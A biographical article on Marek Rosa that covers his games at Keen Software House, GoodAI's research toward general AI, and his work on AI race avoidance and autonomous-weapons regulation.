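# Marek Rosa, game developer and founder of GoodAI

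## Keen Software House and the games that paid for the AI research

Marek Rosa is a Slovak programmer, game developer and entrepreneur who works in Prague. He founded two companies there and has led both as chief executive: Keen Software House, the studio that makes the construction game Space Engineers, and GoodAI, which he set up to build general artificial intelligence. General AI, also called AGI or human-level AI, means a system that can learn and solve about as wide a range of tasks as a human. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, handles only one task or a small family of them. AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016) opens with Rosa's statement that he has pursued general AI since he was 15. Rosa (2012) marked his 33rd birthday in a blog post that January, so the ambition dates from around 1994, long before he had a company or any money to spend on it.

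### Miner Wars and the VRAGE engine

Rosa's first commercial game grew out of a demo he wrote in 2001. He wanted a game in which the player could fly in any direction and destroy the surroundings, and the demo let the user wander around inside an asteroid and break pieces off it. The demo earned no money. According to Keen Software House's *Corporate History*, a timeline from 2011, he lived on freelance programming for the next several years, working on the game at night and saving until he could work on it full time in 2007 or 2008.

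During those years he also wrote the engine, the software that draws a game's scenes and runs its physics. He named it VRAGE, short for "volumetric rage" or "voxel rage". A voxel is a small cell of three-dimensional space, like a pixel in a flat picture. An asteroid built from voxels is solid, so a player can tunnel through it, while most games would model only its surface. Later versions of VRAGE run all of the studio's engineering games, including the sequel to Space Engineers.

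The timeline also dates Rosa's creation of the studio to 2007 or 2008. Later profiles, among them Infinite Universes' *Keen Software House*, written for an exhibition of Czech games, give 2010. The later date fits the year Keen became more than a name for Rosa's own work. Rosa was still the only programmer in 2009, when he put a trailer on YouTube. Dan Wentz, a composer who had worked on the older game Descent, mistook it for a Descent sequel, got in touch and became the second member of the team. Unpaid volunteers followed from April 2010, and that October Keen began selling a very early playable version at a 70% discount, which brought in thousands of euros a day.

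Those advance orders also helped to bring in investors. In *Getting a 1 mil EUR investment was super-simple! (part 1)*, Rosa (2011) credited his success to two years of work on a prototype, a public test version and a couple of thousand copies already sold. After a three-month search, three companies wanted to invest, and the legal papers took another month and a half. Keen announced the deal in March 2011, in a notice that Rainier (2011) reprinted in *'Miner Wars 2081' Gets A Million Dollar Investment*. Despite that headline, the notice gives the sum as one million euros, and it says the money came from private investors. The money was for Miner Wars, VRAGE and other projects not yet public. In January 2012 Rosa (2012) posted a link to an interview about the investment with the Czech outlets Živě.cz and E15, under a Czech title that means "How I got a million-euro investment". By then he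 was watching costs as a director, and he wrote that month that the investors' money was the whole budget and that he could not spend it without having a finished game at the end.

Keen released two games in 2012. Miner Wars Arena was a small arcade game similar to Tunneler, an old digging game. Miner Wars 2081 followed on 28 November, with 31 missions in which the player pilots a mining ship through a solar system with no planets left. The Slovak site Gamesite.sk gave Miner Wars 2081 77% and praised its story and engine, while Eurogamer gave it 3 out of 10 and accused Keen of breaking its promises to players.

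In a postmortem the following May, Rosa (2013) conceded part of that charge. During development he had talked freely about combining a story campaign with a sandbox, or open-ended play in which players set their own goals. He saw the sandbox as a long-term aim, but buyers assumed it would be included, and the game came out without it. The game also required a constant internet connection, a leftover from plans for an online version with many players. Keen dropped the requirement after two months of complaints. Rosa wrote that the game achieved about 70% of what he had envisioned, even leaving the sandbox aside. He still defended the release, saying that the studio's position was shakier than it looked from outside and that he preferred finishing one game to risking everything on a longer wait.

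The game cost about $500,000 to develop and market, well under half of the million euros, and sold over 50,000 copies. Rosa did not explain there what happened to the rest of the investment. But Keen had stayed within budget, had no publisher to answer to, and owned a working engine.

### Space Engineers

Rosa decided to build the missing sandbox rather than a sequel, and work began in April 2013, using the Miner Wars code. Rosa (2013) explained in *Space Engineers announced & Development details* that the idea was about ten years old by then. He had wanted a computer version of LEGO Technic, in which the parts have volume and obey physics. Three programmers and one artist did most of the work on the first version.

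The player is an astronaut among asteroids who builds ships and stations out of blocks that lock into a grid. Each block takes up space and has a function. A lamp lights up only if the grid connects it to a reactor, and the reactor needs uranium. The power fails if the grid breaks, and some devices shut down if they draw too much current. In the more demanding of the two building modes, the player also has to supply the parts. A door takes 40 construction components, ten interior plates, eight steel plates, two motors, two computers and a few smaller items. These are layered so that an attacker must cut through steel before reaching the electronics.

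In *Space Engineers*, ships crumple when they collide, and blocks disappear when they take enough damage. This unplanned feature became one of the game's main attractions. Rosa (2014) recalled in *First-year anniversary of Space Engineers Development* that he asked a colleague whether it was possible and saw a first prototype within days. The finished system took about a month.

Rosa designed features by asking how they would work in real life, but he made exceptions for gameplay, and artificial gravity is the clearest example. The team considered rotating rings, which would not have worked on static asteroids, and tried magnetic boots and a generator that pulls from all sides towards its centre. With that generator, the direction of gravity would have changed with every step across a flat deck. Rosa settled for a physically impossible block that pulls objects within 150 metres in a single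 direction. At first it affected only astronauts and small objects, because two large ships with generators would have pulled each other together, and then one would have pushed the other along.

Keen began selling the game for $20 on 23 October 2013 through Early Access, a section of the online game store Steam for unfinished games. To meet a fixed release date, the team included building, physics and destruction, and left multiplayer and the demanding building mode for later. Rosa said he sold the game so early because players' feedback is a better guide than a developer's assumptions, and because watching people play lifts a team's morale. He had planned an update every two to four weeks, but he enjoyed the first one, a small fix the day after release, so much that Keen moved to one every Thursday. He also chose not to promote the game through the press or advertising, because he thought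 a game that players don't recommend to each other is probably not good.

The audience came largely by word of mouth, according to GamesBeat's *Indie astro-construction sim Space Engineers rockets past 1M copies sold*, but that doesn't show what people were recommending. Miner Wars 2081 also had destructible asteroids and early sales, yet it had sold little more than 50,000 copies six months after release. Space Engineers sold ten times as many in the same span. Much else had changed, including the weekly updates and the sale on Early Access, but the biggest difference in the game itself was that players could now build things and then wreck them.

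Every sales figure for Space Engineers comes from Keen or Rosa. Rosa announced 100,000 copies on 11 November 2013, three weeks after launch. The trade magazine MCV reported 500,000 about six months after launch. Sales reached one million in October 2014, according to a Keen announcement covered in Engadget's *Space Engineers assemble a million sales* (2014) and GamesIndustry.biz's *Space Engineers hits million sold milestone*. Keen also said that 230,000 people were playing each week. A year later, DSOGaming's *Space Engineers has sold so far over 1.6 million copies* gave the figure as 1.6 million.

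After that, the sales figures appear in biographies of Rosa, which do not date them. The biography accompanying Danaylov's (2017) interview, *GoodAI CEO Marek Rosa on the General AI Challenge*, gives more than two million in March 2017. The one beneath Rosa's (2017) *Statement on Space Engineers GitHub* gives more than four million that August. Sales are unlikely to have doubled in five months, so the March figure was probably out of date. Keen's count had passed five million by 2024.

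### Medieval Engineers and the source code

Rosa announced a second construction game, Medieval Engineers, on 13 January 2015, while Space Engineers was still unfinished. Players would build castles and siege engines using only what people had between the 5th and 15th centuries. The main technical novelty was structural integrity, a running calculation of whether a building can support itself, so a wall collapses once a trebuchet has destroyed enough of its supports. Rosa later noted in *Medieval Engineers* (2020) that the game won a technical prize at the Czech Game of the Year awards for 2014.

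Rosa expected players to ask why he was starting another game before finishing Space Engineers. In *Medieval Engineers*, Rosa (2015) answered that new staff were doing the work and that the two games shared one code base, so each would gain from the other. Space Engineers gained newer graphics technology from the medieval game, as well as its terrain generator, which made it easy to fill space with new asteroids.

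Medieval Engineers fared worse under the arrangement. It went on sale in Early Access on 19 February 2015, with an advertised 25% discount for owners of Space Engineers (Keen Software House, 2015). By May 2016, Rosa was telling players to think of the current version as a demo (*KeenSWH Team Structure + New Medieval Engineers Leadership*, 2016). He suspended its weekly updates and appointed a new lead, Tim Toxopeus, who had played the two games for over 1,000 hours before applying for a job. Even so, the game averaged fewer than 100 simultaneous players in early 2020, down from a peak of under 4,000 reported in Mein-MMO's *Steam game leaves Early Access after a year without updates*.

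On 17 March 2020 Keen declared Medieval Engineers finished, fixed some serious bugs and ended development. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Medieval Engineers has ended development with one final small update* pointed out that the game had gone about a year without a substantial update while the studio concentrated on Space Engineers. Players were angry, and 85% of that month's Steam reviews were negative. Volunteers resumed development in 2022 as a "Community Edition".

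Rosa had already published the complete source code of Keen's more successful game, Space Engineers, and of VRAGE on 14 May 2015 (Rosa, 2015). The release was for modders, the players who write modifications ("mods") for a game. They had previously worked through an official interface that reached only some of the game's functions. Now they could change anything, and could even make what was in effect a different game.

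Keen kept the copyright, allowed people to use the code only in mods for Space Engineers, and required everyone who used such a mod to own the game, so the code was not open source in the usual sense. Rosa also set aside $100,000 for people who wanted to attempt large conversions, and was considering paying it out through grants, interest-free loans and help with crowdfunding.

Rosa acknowledged that competitors could copy the code, but said that if the game was so easy to clone, Keen was probably not doing anything special. He also said that cheating in multiplayer would become easier, though exposing flaws would force the studio to fix them faster. The modding community was already large. GamesIndustry.biz's *Keen offers $100k for Space Engineers mods* reported more than 3,000 mods and 100,000 shared items on Steam.

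The experiment lasted a little over two years. In August 2017 Rosa stopped updating the public code and gave a few modders access to the studio's internal copy, arguing that they would have newer code and that Keen could merge their work more easily. In comments under his post, some modders objected that newcomers had learned to mod by reading the public code and would now have to prove themselves without it.

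### From programmer to chief executive

Rosa's job changed as the studio grew. He wrote Miner Wars alone before hiring people, and in the 2013 postmortem he blamed himself for hiring too fast and for keeping people he had known from the start did not fit. He also thought he had delegated too much. Keen had grown from five people to over 50 within a year or two, and in May 2016 Rosa delegated more, handing the daily running of the games to their team leads, Petr Minarik for Space Engineers and Toxopeus for Medieval Engineers. He still set the general direction.

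By then he was running a second company, GoodAI, which dates its start to January 2014, less than three months after Space Engineers went on sale. In a blog post that August, Rosa (2014) mentioned colleagues working on a "super-secret AI project", but he didn't announce GoodAI publicly until mid-2015.

The 1.6 million copies of Space Engineers sold by October 2015 would have brought in $32 million at the full price of $20, before discounts, Steam's commission, taxes, wages and anything due to the investors of 2011. The $10 million of his own money that Rosa put into GoodAI was therefore a large part of what the game can have earned by then. Because he funded GoodAI himself, he had no outside backer to satisfy. He told AI Business in 2016 that the company could do basic research without having to release a product within a year or two. It employed 30 researchers that May, about twice the size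 of the 14-person Space Engineers team.

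## GoodAI's search for general AI, 2014 to 2022

GoodAI began in January 2014 as a team inside Keen Software House. The team gave its first public talk in March 2015, at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Rosa introduced the project on his blog on 8 April, in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment* (Rosa, 2015). He wrote that the team had 15 computer scientists and engineers and that he expected human-level AI to take ten years or more. He wanted to move the team into a sister company because AI research at a game studio might confuse business partners. He announced that company on 7 July, in *Announcing GoodAI* (Rosa, 2015). By 2016 he was both its chief executive and its chief technology officer, and GoodAI describes him as a programmer and researcher who takes part in the daily work.

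Counts of GoodAI's staff differ. Rosa wrote in January 2016 that the company had grown from 10 to 30 researchers during 2015, and he repeated the figure of 30 that August. GoodAI's timeline gives 20 for that month.

In *GoodAI One Year Later*, Rosa (2016) wrote that he had kept adding money after the first $10 million and was prepared to hold at least $10 million in reserve. He expected income to come eventually from royalties on products that used GoodAI's technology. He also liked the idea of selling small stakes to the public, since dividends from an AI company could give people an income once machines had taken their jobs.

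Rosa wanted general AI because it could improve itself. In the April 2015 post, he asked readers to imagine a computer as capable as a smart human. Its owners would ask it to design a better version of itself, then have each new version do the same, until the result was perhaps a million times more capable than a person. He thought such a machine could cure diseases and discover natural laws too complex for humans, and that people would never have to invent anything again. He wanted to get there "as fast as possible" for these benefits.

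That phrase became part of the company's mission, which in 2016 was to develop general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. That version did not include the word "safe", but around 2021 GoodAI's PR manager, Will Millership, described the aim as "safe general AI" in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly: GoodAI aims to fund research on fundamental AI challenge*.

In April 2015 Rosa had written only that there were some risks, which people would have to address carefully "when the time comes". One reader asked in the comments how anyone could control a machine so much smarter than its makers. Another answered that being nice to humans would be the easiest way for a true AI to reach its goals, and Rosa fully agreed. The first reader then raised a harder case, a machine that locks people up because its makers told it to keep them safe. By August 2016 GoodAI had an AI safety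 team, and that autumn Rosa made a more technical argument.

### Intelligence as a search

GoodAI's early results were modest. One program learned to play the video game Pong from screen pixels and a reward signal, and another learned a maze game that rewarded it only after it completed several actions in order. The company also released Brain Simulator, a free visual tool for connecting AI modules into an "artificial brain". Rosa planned to let players build such brains for characters in Space Engineers and Medieval Engineers and train them by reward, punishment or example, which would give his researchers millions of unpaid trainers.

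During that first year the team tried various approaches. In the second year it worked more on strategy than on programs. Its main product was a November 2016 document, *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, in which Rosa and Jan Feyereisl, a research scientist at the company, set out the principles behind GoodAI's research.

Rosa and Feyereisl start from the idea that most solvable problems amount to a search for a course of action that works. They see intelligence as a tool for finding the best available solution quickly and with few resources. Trying every possibility is impractical for any problem of interest, so an intelligent system needs skills. They define a skill as any assumption about a problem that narrows the search or points it in a more promising direction. Recognising an edge in a picture and using language both count as skills. A skill does not have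 to be perfect, and it is also a bias because it rules out some solutions in advance.

The most valuable skills are those that help a system acquire more skills. This is the basis of gradual learning, in which each new ability builds on earlier ones and makes the next quicker to learn. Guided learning adds a teacher who knows which skills are worth having and presents them in a sensible order.

Their example is a newborn child who has to learn to get to the airport. If she tries movements at random, she has almost no chance, because there are far too many situations and actions to explore. If her parents first teach her to crawl, then to walk and open doors, she can search for a route using those skills instead of muscle movements.

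A teacher can shorten a learner's search by confirming intermediate steps. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with ten options at each. A learner who finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded faces 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sequences. If a teacher splits the task into two halves of five steps and confirms each one separately, the learner faces 2 × 10⁵, or 200,000. The reduction depends on the teacher knowing a useful halfway point. Rosa and Feyereisl gave no calculation of this kind and left the mathematics to a later version.

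GoodAI would not have to choose the system's final goal at the start, just as parents can teach a child to walk without knowing whether she will later need to get to an airport or become a dentist. Programmers would build in a few general abilities, such as reusing skills, and the system would learn the rest.

Rosa and Feyereisl divided the work into stages. The AI would first copy simple skills from a teacher, who would correct its errors. It would then learn language and explore on its own, rarely needing the built-in error signal. Finally, it would reach human level and keep improving itself. A separate roadmap listed the skills in order, partly following Jean Piaget's account of child development. By this standard, even chess remained an open problem, because existing programs had not learned it by building on simpler skills. Rosa and Feyereisl also proposed an institute to compare such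 roadmaps and a prize for gradual learning, which became the AI Roadmap Institute and the General AI Challenge.

### Why the child does not fly

The framework's safety argument depends on the same reuse of skills. A system that learns everything in pursuit of one objective may find a way of reaching it that its makers did not want. A system that has already been taught a range of skills is more likely to combine them, because that takes less searching than inventing new behaviour. The child on her way to the airport, for example, walks and opens doors rather than teaching herself to fly. Rosa and Feyereisl concluded that gradual teaching could reduce the risk of a harmful strategy, but did not claim that it would remove the risk.

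They use the example of the flying child again in their critical review of the approach, this time to show a drawback. Flying might be the better way to travel, but a child who always walks will never find out. They call this "development bias". The safety benefit and the loss of performance therefore both come from the system staying close to its lessons. Developers who want better solutions have to let it search more widely, but the more widely it searches, the weaker the argument for its safety becomes.

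GoodAI's own plan led in that direction, toward an AI that would explore by itself and eventually improve itself beyond human level. The argument is strongest for the early stages, when the system can do little harm anyway. Rosa and Feyereisl admitted they had no guarantee that the AI would carry on as expected after the teacher's feedback stopped, rather than "descend into chaos".

Familiar skills that a teacher approved separately can also do harm in combinations the teacher did not approve. For example, a child who can walk and open doors can walk into traffic. The framework includes no experiment testing whether gradually taught systems invent fewer harmful strategies.

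### The School for AI

GoodAI planned to apply these ideas in a training environment called the School for AI. Its designers would write a series of learning tasks, each preferably teaching or testing one new skill. They would train a program on the series, see where it failed, and then improve both the tasks and the program.

In December 2016 Rosa described three simulated worlds for the lessons: a basic flat one, a more advanced flat one called ToyWorld, and a three-dimensional version of ToyWorld. The School ran inside Brain Simulator. According to GoodAI's *School for AI*, the software's manual, every program had the same fixed set of inputs and outputs, so that one design could go through many lessons.

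The researcher Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues developed a similar environment, CommAI-env, in which a program received only messages from its teacher and no images. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, a 2016 workshop paper, Rosa and Feyereisl suspected that this would make it harder to judge which tasks were easy. With pictures, a designer can move from simple patterns to complex ones. They added that nobody had settled how much sensory experience a machine needs to understand language.

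The School's designers also found it slow and difficult to explain a task to a program that shared no words with them, so they moved language learning to an early point in the lessons.

The School did not last long as a public project. Brain Simulator's public code last changed on 11 April 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. GoodAI's timeline lists the start of the School's development but no program that completed its lessons.

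### Badger

By the end of 2019 GoodAI had a new design, which Rosa, Olga Afanasjeva (the company's chief operating officer) and colleagues described in *BADGER* (2019). They named it after the honey badger, an animal they admired for its problem-solving and stubbornness. They called the work preliminary and said they were publishing it partly to recruit staff.

A Badger agent is a single decision-making system made of many small units, called experts. All the experts follow one shared rule, or "policy", usually in the form of a neural network, but each has its own memory. At every step an expert takes in messages from other experts, and sometimes data from outside, then updates its memory and sends out messages. In symbols, the rule f turns an expert's memory h and its inputs x into a new memory h′ and outgoing messages m:

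(h′, m) = f(h, x; θ)

The letter θ stands for the rule's adjustable numbers, its weights. Learning takes place at two levels:

- In the inner loop, which corresponds to the agent's lifetime, θ stays fixed. The agent can adapt to a task only through the experts' messages and changes in their memories.
- In the outer loop, which resembles evolution, training adjusts θ over many tasks and favours rules with which agents adapt quickly.

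An ordinary neural network learns by changing its weights. In Badger, training is supposed to find a rule, shared by a group of experts, that lets them learn without further changes to the weights. Rosa later compared this rule to DNA, which is the same in all of a person's cells even though the cells are in different states.

The experts share one rule because, if each had its own, training could store the solutions to particular tasks in the different rules. A single small rule does not have room for that, so Rosa and colleagues hoped it would instead hold a general method of cooperation. Sharing a rule also meant that developers could enlarge an agent by copying experts, with no new training. But experts with the same memory and inputs behave identically, which makes a group of them useless, so GoodAI had to give them different starting memories, inputs or labels.

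The main experiment was a guessing game. In one version, an agent with three experts had to find three hidden numbers. After each guess, the agent received a signal showing how far off it was. Only one expert got this signal, so the information had to reach the other two through messages. When training counted only the final guess, the agent's guesses swung back and forth and reached the targets at the twentieth and last step. When training rewarded speed, the agent moved its guesses toward the targets immediately and tried to keep them there. The weights did not change during a game, so the agent adapted only through messages and memories.

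Another version tested whether one rule could handle a changing number of targets. The experts sent their values to addresses, one for each number, so a longer list needed more addresses but no change to the network. At first the researchers changed the addresses only once every 2,000 batches of training examples. Without this easier start, the agent got stuck giving the same average answer for every number. Later they trained it on lists of three to six numbers, with 5 to 40 experts, and tested it on lists of up to ten. It did quite well on shorter lists. Its accuracy fell on longer ones, though it still did better than chance and than giving the same average answer for every number.

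That is a small but real kind of generalisation, because an ordinary network with three outputs cannot produce a fourth. But finding numbers from an error signal is a standard optimisation problem, and Rosa and colleagues did not compare Badger with an established method. They also wrote that their trained rules would most likely not work outside the training tasks. Every prototype ran on toy problems, with about 100 experts at most. The team still listed evidence of gradual learning, the idea on which GoodAI had built its programme, as future work.

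They also acknowledged that training at two levels could easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. They argued that one very large training run would be worthwhile if it cut the computation needed for everyone's later training by 5%. That holds only if the resulting rule is general, and their experiments had not produced such a rule.

### Grants and the view from 2022

On 10 August 2020, at a workshop with speakers from DeepMind, Google Brain, MIT and other institutions, GoodAI announced a $300,000 fund for outside researchers to work on questions related to Badger (GoodAI, 2020). The first grant went to the team of Tomáš Mikolov, who was by then at CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CIIRC, *GoodAI grant for Tomáš Mikolov*). VentureBeat reported that by about 2021 the programme had awarded over $650,000 to nine projects, all of it Rosa's money. The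 total later reached $900,000, and GoodAI has since stopped giving new grants.

The grants supported work well beyond Badger. GoodAI lists eight resulting papers, on subjects that include robot hands, evolutionary algorithms and how a program can discover goals for itself. The same page lists questions for applicants, several about Badger's basic claims. One is how to prove that an agent learns a new task in the inner loop rather than using what the outer loop has already stored. Another is how to show that the shared rule works beyond its training tasks.

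Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, doubted the goal itself. LeCun held that general intelligence cannot exist, because even human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities. His objection is weak against the 2016 framework, whose goal was only a machine that solves as many tasks as most humans, at least as accurately. It is stronger against Rosa's 2022 definition, an AI that could adapt to any kind of task.

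He gave that definition in *Marek Rosa*, an interview with prg.ai, an initiative that promotes AI in Prague. He said that many people do not believe general AI is possible, or see no need for it if engineers can train a separate system for each job. He answered that general AI is in some ways just narrow AI whose task is to improve learning algorithms, so researchers can use the tools they already have. That makes the goal easier to approach, but it does not show that the process would reach human level. He also argued that general AI is desirable because one system could automate whatever people want automated, in medicine, mining, science or even politics, and save a great deal of labour.

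Rosa also said he had pursued general AI directly because he did not want separate teams to solve narrow problems in the hope of combining the results later. He accepted that his company might be "completely stuck for the first five years". When he founded it, he had thought an AI winter, a period of low interest and funding, might be coming.

In 2022, eight years after the search began, Rosa said that Badger had given his team and outside researchers a common language but "hasn't reaped practical results yet". He did not dispute the harshest criticism he had received, that GoodAI had not shown its approach to be more efficient than the alternatives. The company had run only small experiments on how agents communicate and coordinate, and it had yet to show that they could learn any kind of task without a fixed end point. He was already turning to a game that would use pre-trained language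 models and to groups of drones.

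## The AI Roadmap Institute and the effort to avoid an AI race

Alongside their 2016 framework, Rosa and Feyereisl had proposed an institute to compare plans for general AI and a prize for gradual learning. Rosa went ahead with both, which he intended to speed up the search for general AI. During 2017 he and his colleagues also used them to address the possibility that developers competing to build general AI first would neglect safety or break agreements.

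### The institute and its founding date

A roadmap is a diagram of possible steps towards general AI, or of possible futures around its arrival. Research groups write such plans in their own technical vocabulary, which makes the plans hard to compare. The AI Roadmap Institute was meant to translate them into common terms and publish a summary, ideally a single picture, showing where they agree, where they differ and which stages need new research. In the abstract of a 2016 conference talk, Rosa divided roadmaps into research roadmaps, which show how to reach general AI, and "safety/futuristic" ones, which explore how to keep humanity safe and what the years afterwards might bring.

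Sources give different founding dates because the institute took shape over several months. The company timeline in GoodAI's *About* lists it under August 2016, but Rosa wrote that month that he was still "entertaining the idea". In their workshop paper that autumn, Rosa and Feyereisl described themselves as "founding and starting" it. GoodAI's *Events* gives the founding date as 8 December 2016, when the team presented the institute in Barcelona at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. This is the best date available. Some sources give January 2017, but that can only be the date of a later announcement.

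Rosa called the institute independent, but it had close ties to GoodAI. Feyereisl was its executive director, and the company supplied the rest of the team. Outside researchers, including Julian Togelius of New York University and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, were collaborators and advisers.

Almost all of the AI Roadmap Institute's known activity took place in 2017. It took part in a workshop on consciousness in Tokyo in March and held one on the search for general AI in Prague in April. On 10 May it gave a talk in Berlin subtitled "How to get to general AI fast?" The last event on its list is a workshop on how to avoid an AI race, held less than three weeks later, but it also helped organise a workshop in Tokyo that October. GoodAI now mentions the institute among its past activities.

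### The Prague workshop

The race workshop took place at GoodAI's head office on 29 May 2017, according to the participants' report, although the event list gives the date as 28 May, a Sunday. Four of the six participants came from GoodAI, but Rosa did not take part. The other two were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Martin Holec of Masaryk University.

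*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) predicts that the abilities of the first general AI will grow exponentially, making it hard for other developers to catch up. A developer who believes that second place is worthless has a reason to cut short safety work, which is slow and tedious. The result could be a very powerful system that nobody has tested properly.

The group tried two ways of drawing such futures. The first, used for the period before general AI exists, was a timeline of successive situations, with the relevant people, actions and risks listed beside each one. The second was a branching diagram in which each point is a situation and each link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. GoodAI had prepared one of these diagrams before the workshop, starting from an imaginary company, C1, that has just built the first general AI, and had coloured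 the outcomes like traffic lights.

Uncertainty about timing complicated both methods, because a plan for the next few years looks very different from a plan for the next century. The participants suggested thinking in probabilities, for example by asking what roadmap would suit a hypothetical 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance of its arriving between 15 and 400 years from now. They also worried that if developers kept announcing that general AI was near and it did not come, investors and safety researchers might stop believing them and ignore a real warning.

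The main proposal was to begin cooperation where little money is at stake, for example by training talent together or having safety researchers work with companies. Keeping small promises would give partners some reason to trust each other with larger ones. Problems such as making AI systems interpretable are good places to start, because they matter now and will still matter if general AI is far off. New members could also join an alliance gradually.

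Afanasjeva and colleagues also imagined an "AI safety helpline" that developers could ask for advice without giving their names or saying what they were building, so they would not risk losing a competitive advantage. This would reach secretive groups that would never join an alliance. But an adviser who knows nothing about a project can give only general advice, and developers who have decided to skip safety work would not call.

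### Why sharing information can make a race more dangerous

The workshop report warned that some intuitive forms of cooperation might reduce safety. It did not explain why, but cited a mathematical model that does. The 2013 version of that work, *Racing to the precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, describes n teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

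A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

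s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than that. Safety therefore falls as enmity and the number of teams rise. It increases with µ, because skimping gains a team little when ability decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out two more cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which every team knows everybody's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

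| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing about capabilities can increase the danger because teams can tell when cutting safety would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. Sharing technology or agreeing on common aims can still help by reducing enmity, and merging teams usually helps by reducing their number. Publishing progress reports looks just as cooperative but can raise the danger. But in the middle row of the table, two moderately hostile teams are safer when each knows both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own.

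The model is deliberately simple, with one round, equal enmity between all teams and no regulator, and its percentages are not estimates of real risk. But it can be used to judge the Prague proposals. The helpline looks good by this measure, since it could make precautions easier to take without revealing anyone's progress. Comparing research roadmaps, the institute's original task, looks more doubtful if the roadmaps reveal each group's progress.

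### Rosa's own view of the race

In *AI Race Avoidance*, a summary of the Prague workshop, Rosa (2017) set out the questions he found hardest. They included how to make the winner of a race keep earlier agreements, and how to guarantee a safe future if some developers refuse to cooperate or nobody knows they exist. He thought the same difficulties appear inside a single team, so a mechanism for cooperation would have to work for colleagues as well as governments.

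He took part in the next workshop, on 13 October 2017, at the Tokyo office of the AI company Araya. The 14 participants included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute and researchers from Cambridge, Tokyo and Peking universities. The report by Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership is less critical of competition than the Prague report. The three describe competition as natural and possibly useful, because it focuses effort and favours the best solutions, and they prefer guiding or managing the race to avoiding it. The organisers therefore planned to rename the second round of their contest, which they had been calling "AI Race Avoidance".

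Rosa and colleagues also questioned the assumption that the winner takes everything. They considered that several developers might instead advance at a similar pace, as the Soviet Union and the United States did early in the space race. They worked on the assumption that companies in 2017 were competing over narrow AI and the people who could build it, and that a widely recognised race for self-improving general AI might begin later, possibly in 15 years.

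Rosa and his colleagues hoped for a future in which it is "okay to come second". They suggested that developers write rules as if no one knew who would win, since even a confident developer may lose. This addresses the first step in the chain of events they feared, because a team that can accept second place has less reason to cut safety. It does not settle how to make a future winner share, which they listed among their unanswered questions.

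They also wrote that people were a greater risk than AI at that point and that fearmongering could lead to excessive regulation, which developers might then ignore.

Rosa was more willing to support a ban when it came to weapons. In August 2017 he signed an open letter to the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Stop Killer Robots (2017) published the list of signatories, which includes Rosa as founder of GoodAI. Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots*, counted founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies among the signatories. Rosa gave the number of firms as 116, but that is probably the number of people who signed.

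His main worry was cheap drones. In *My view on the recent call to regulate autonomous weapons*, Rosa (2017) put the price of a drone at about $100 and the cost of each American soldier deployed in Afghanistan at $2.1 million, so a million drones would cost $100 million and a million soldiers $2.1 trillion. The comparison overstates the saving because it sets the price of a machine against the full cost of keeping a person in the field, but an army would still save a great deal. He also feared that terrorists would attack more often if they no longer had to risk their own lives.

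Rosa opposed only those military robots that decide for themselves whom to kill. He expected some countries to ignore a ban but still supported one, arguing that the police do not use torture just because the mafia does. He also argued that a United Nations ban would allow sanctions against countries that broke it. He was less sure in his summary of the Prague workshop, which lists as an open question whether a ban is wise if enemies ignore it. GoodAI later developed intelligent drone swarms under the name Prometheus.

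### Round one of the General AI Challenge

Rosa and Feyereisl had suggested a prize of millions of dollars for an agent that learns gradually. GoodAI started smaller when it launched the General AI Challenge on 15 February 2017. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, Rosa (2017) offered $50,000 for a six-month "warm-up" round and allocated $5 million to the whole contest over several years, hoping to reach general AI before the money ran out.

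*General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) explains the rules. Entrants had to build a program that learned by exchanging bytes with a test environment, which GoodAI based on CommAI-env. The program received a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones, but no signal when one task ended and another began. Teams trained their programs on a public series of tasks, and GoodAI then tested them on a hidden series. To pass a task, a program had to solve several examples in a row, each within a limited number of steps. The winner would be the program that finished the hidden series in the fewest steps, within 24 hours on the same hardware.

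The program also had to learn a third task in fewer steps once it had learned the first two, and to return to an old task without relearning it from scratch. Feyereisl and colleagues admitted that using fewer steps would not prove that gradual learning had occurred. A second prize category rewarded the best idea, with or without a working program.

Some people also found the tasks confusing. Frank Buss, a programmer, commented on Rosa's launch post that he could not solve the simplest sample task until he read its code. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that some of the company's human testers had also got stuck at the start, although every task had been solved by somebody.

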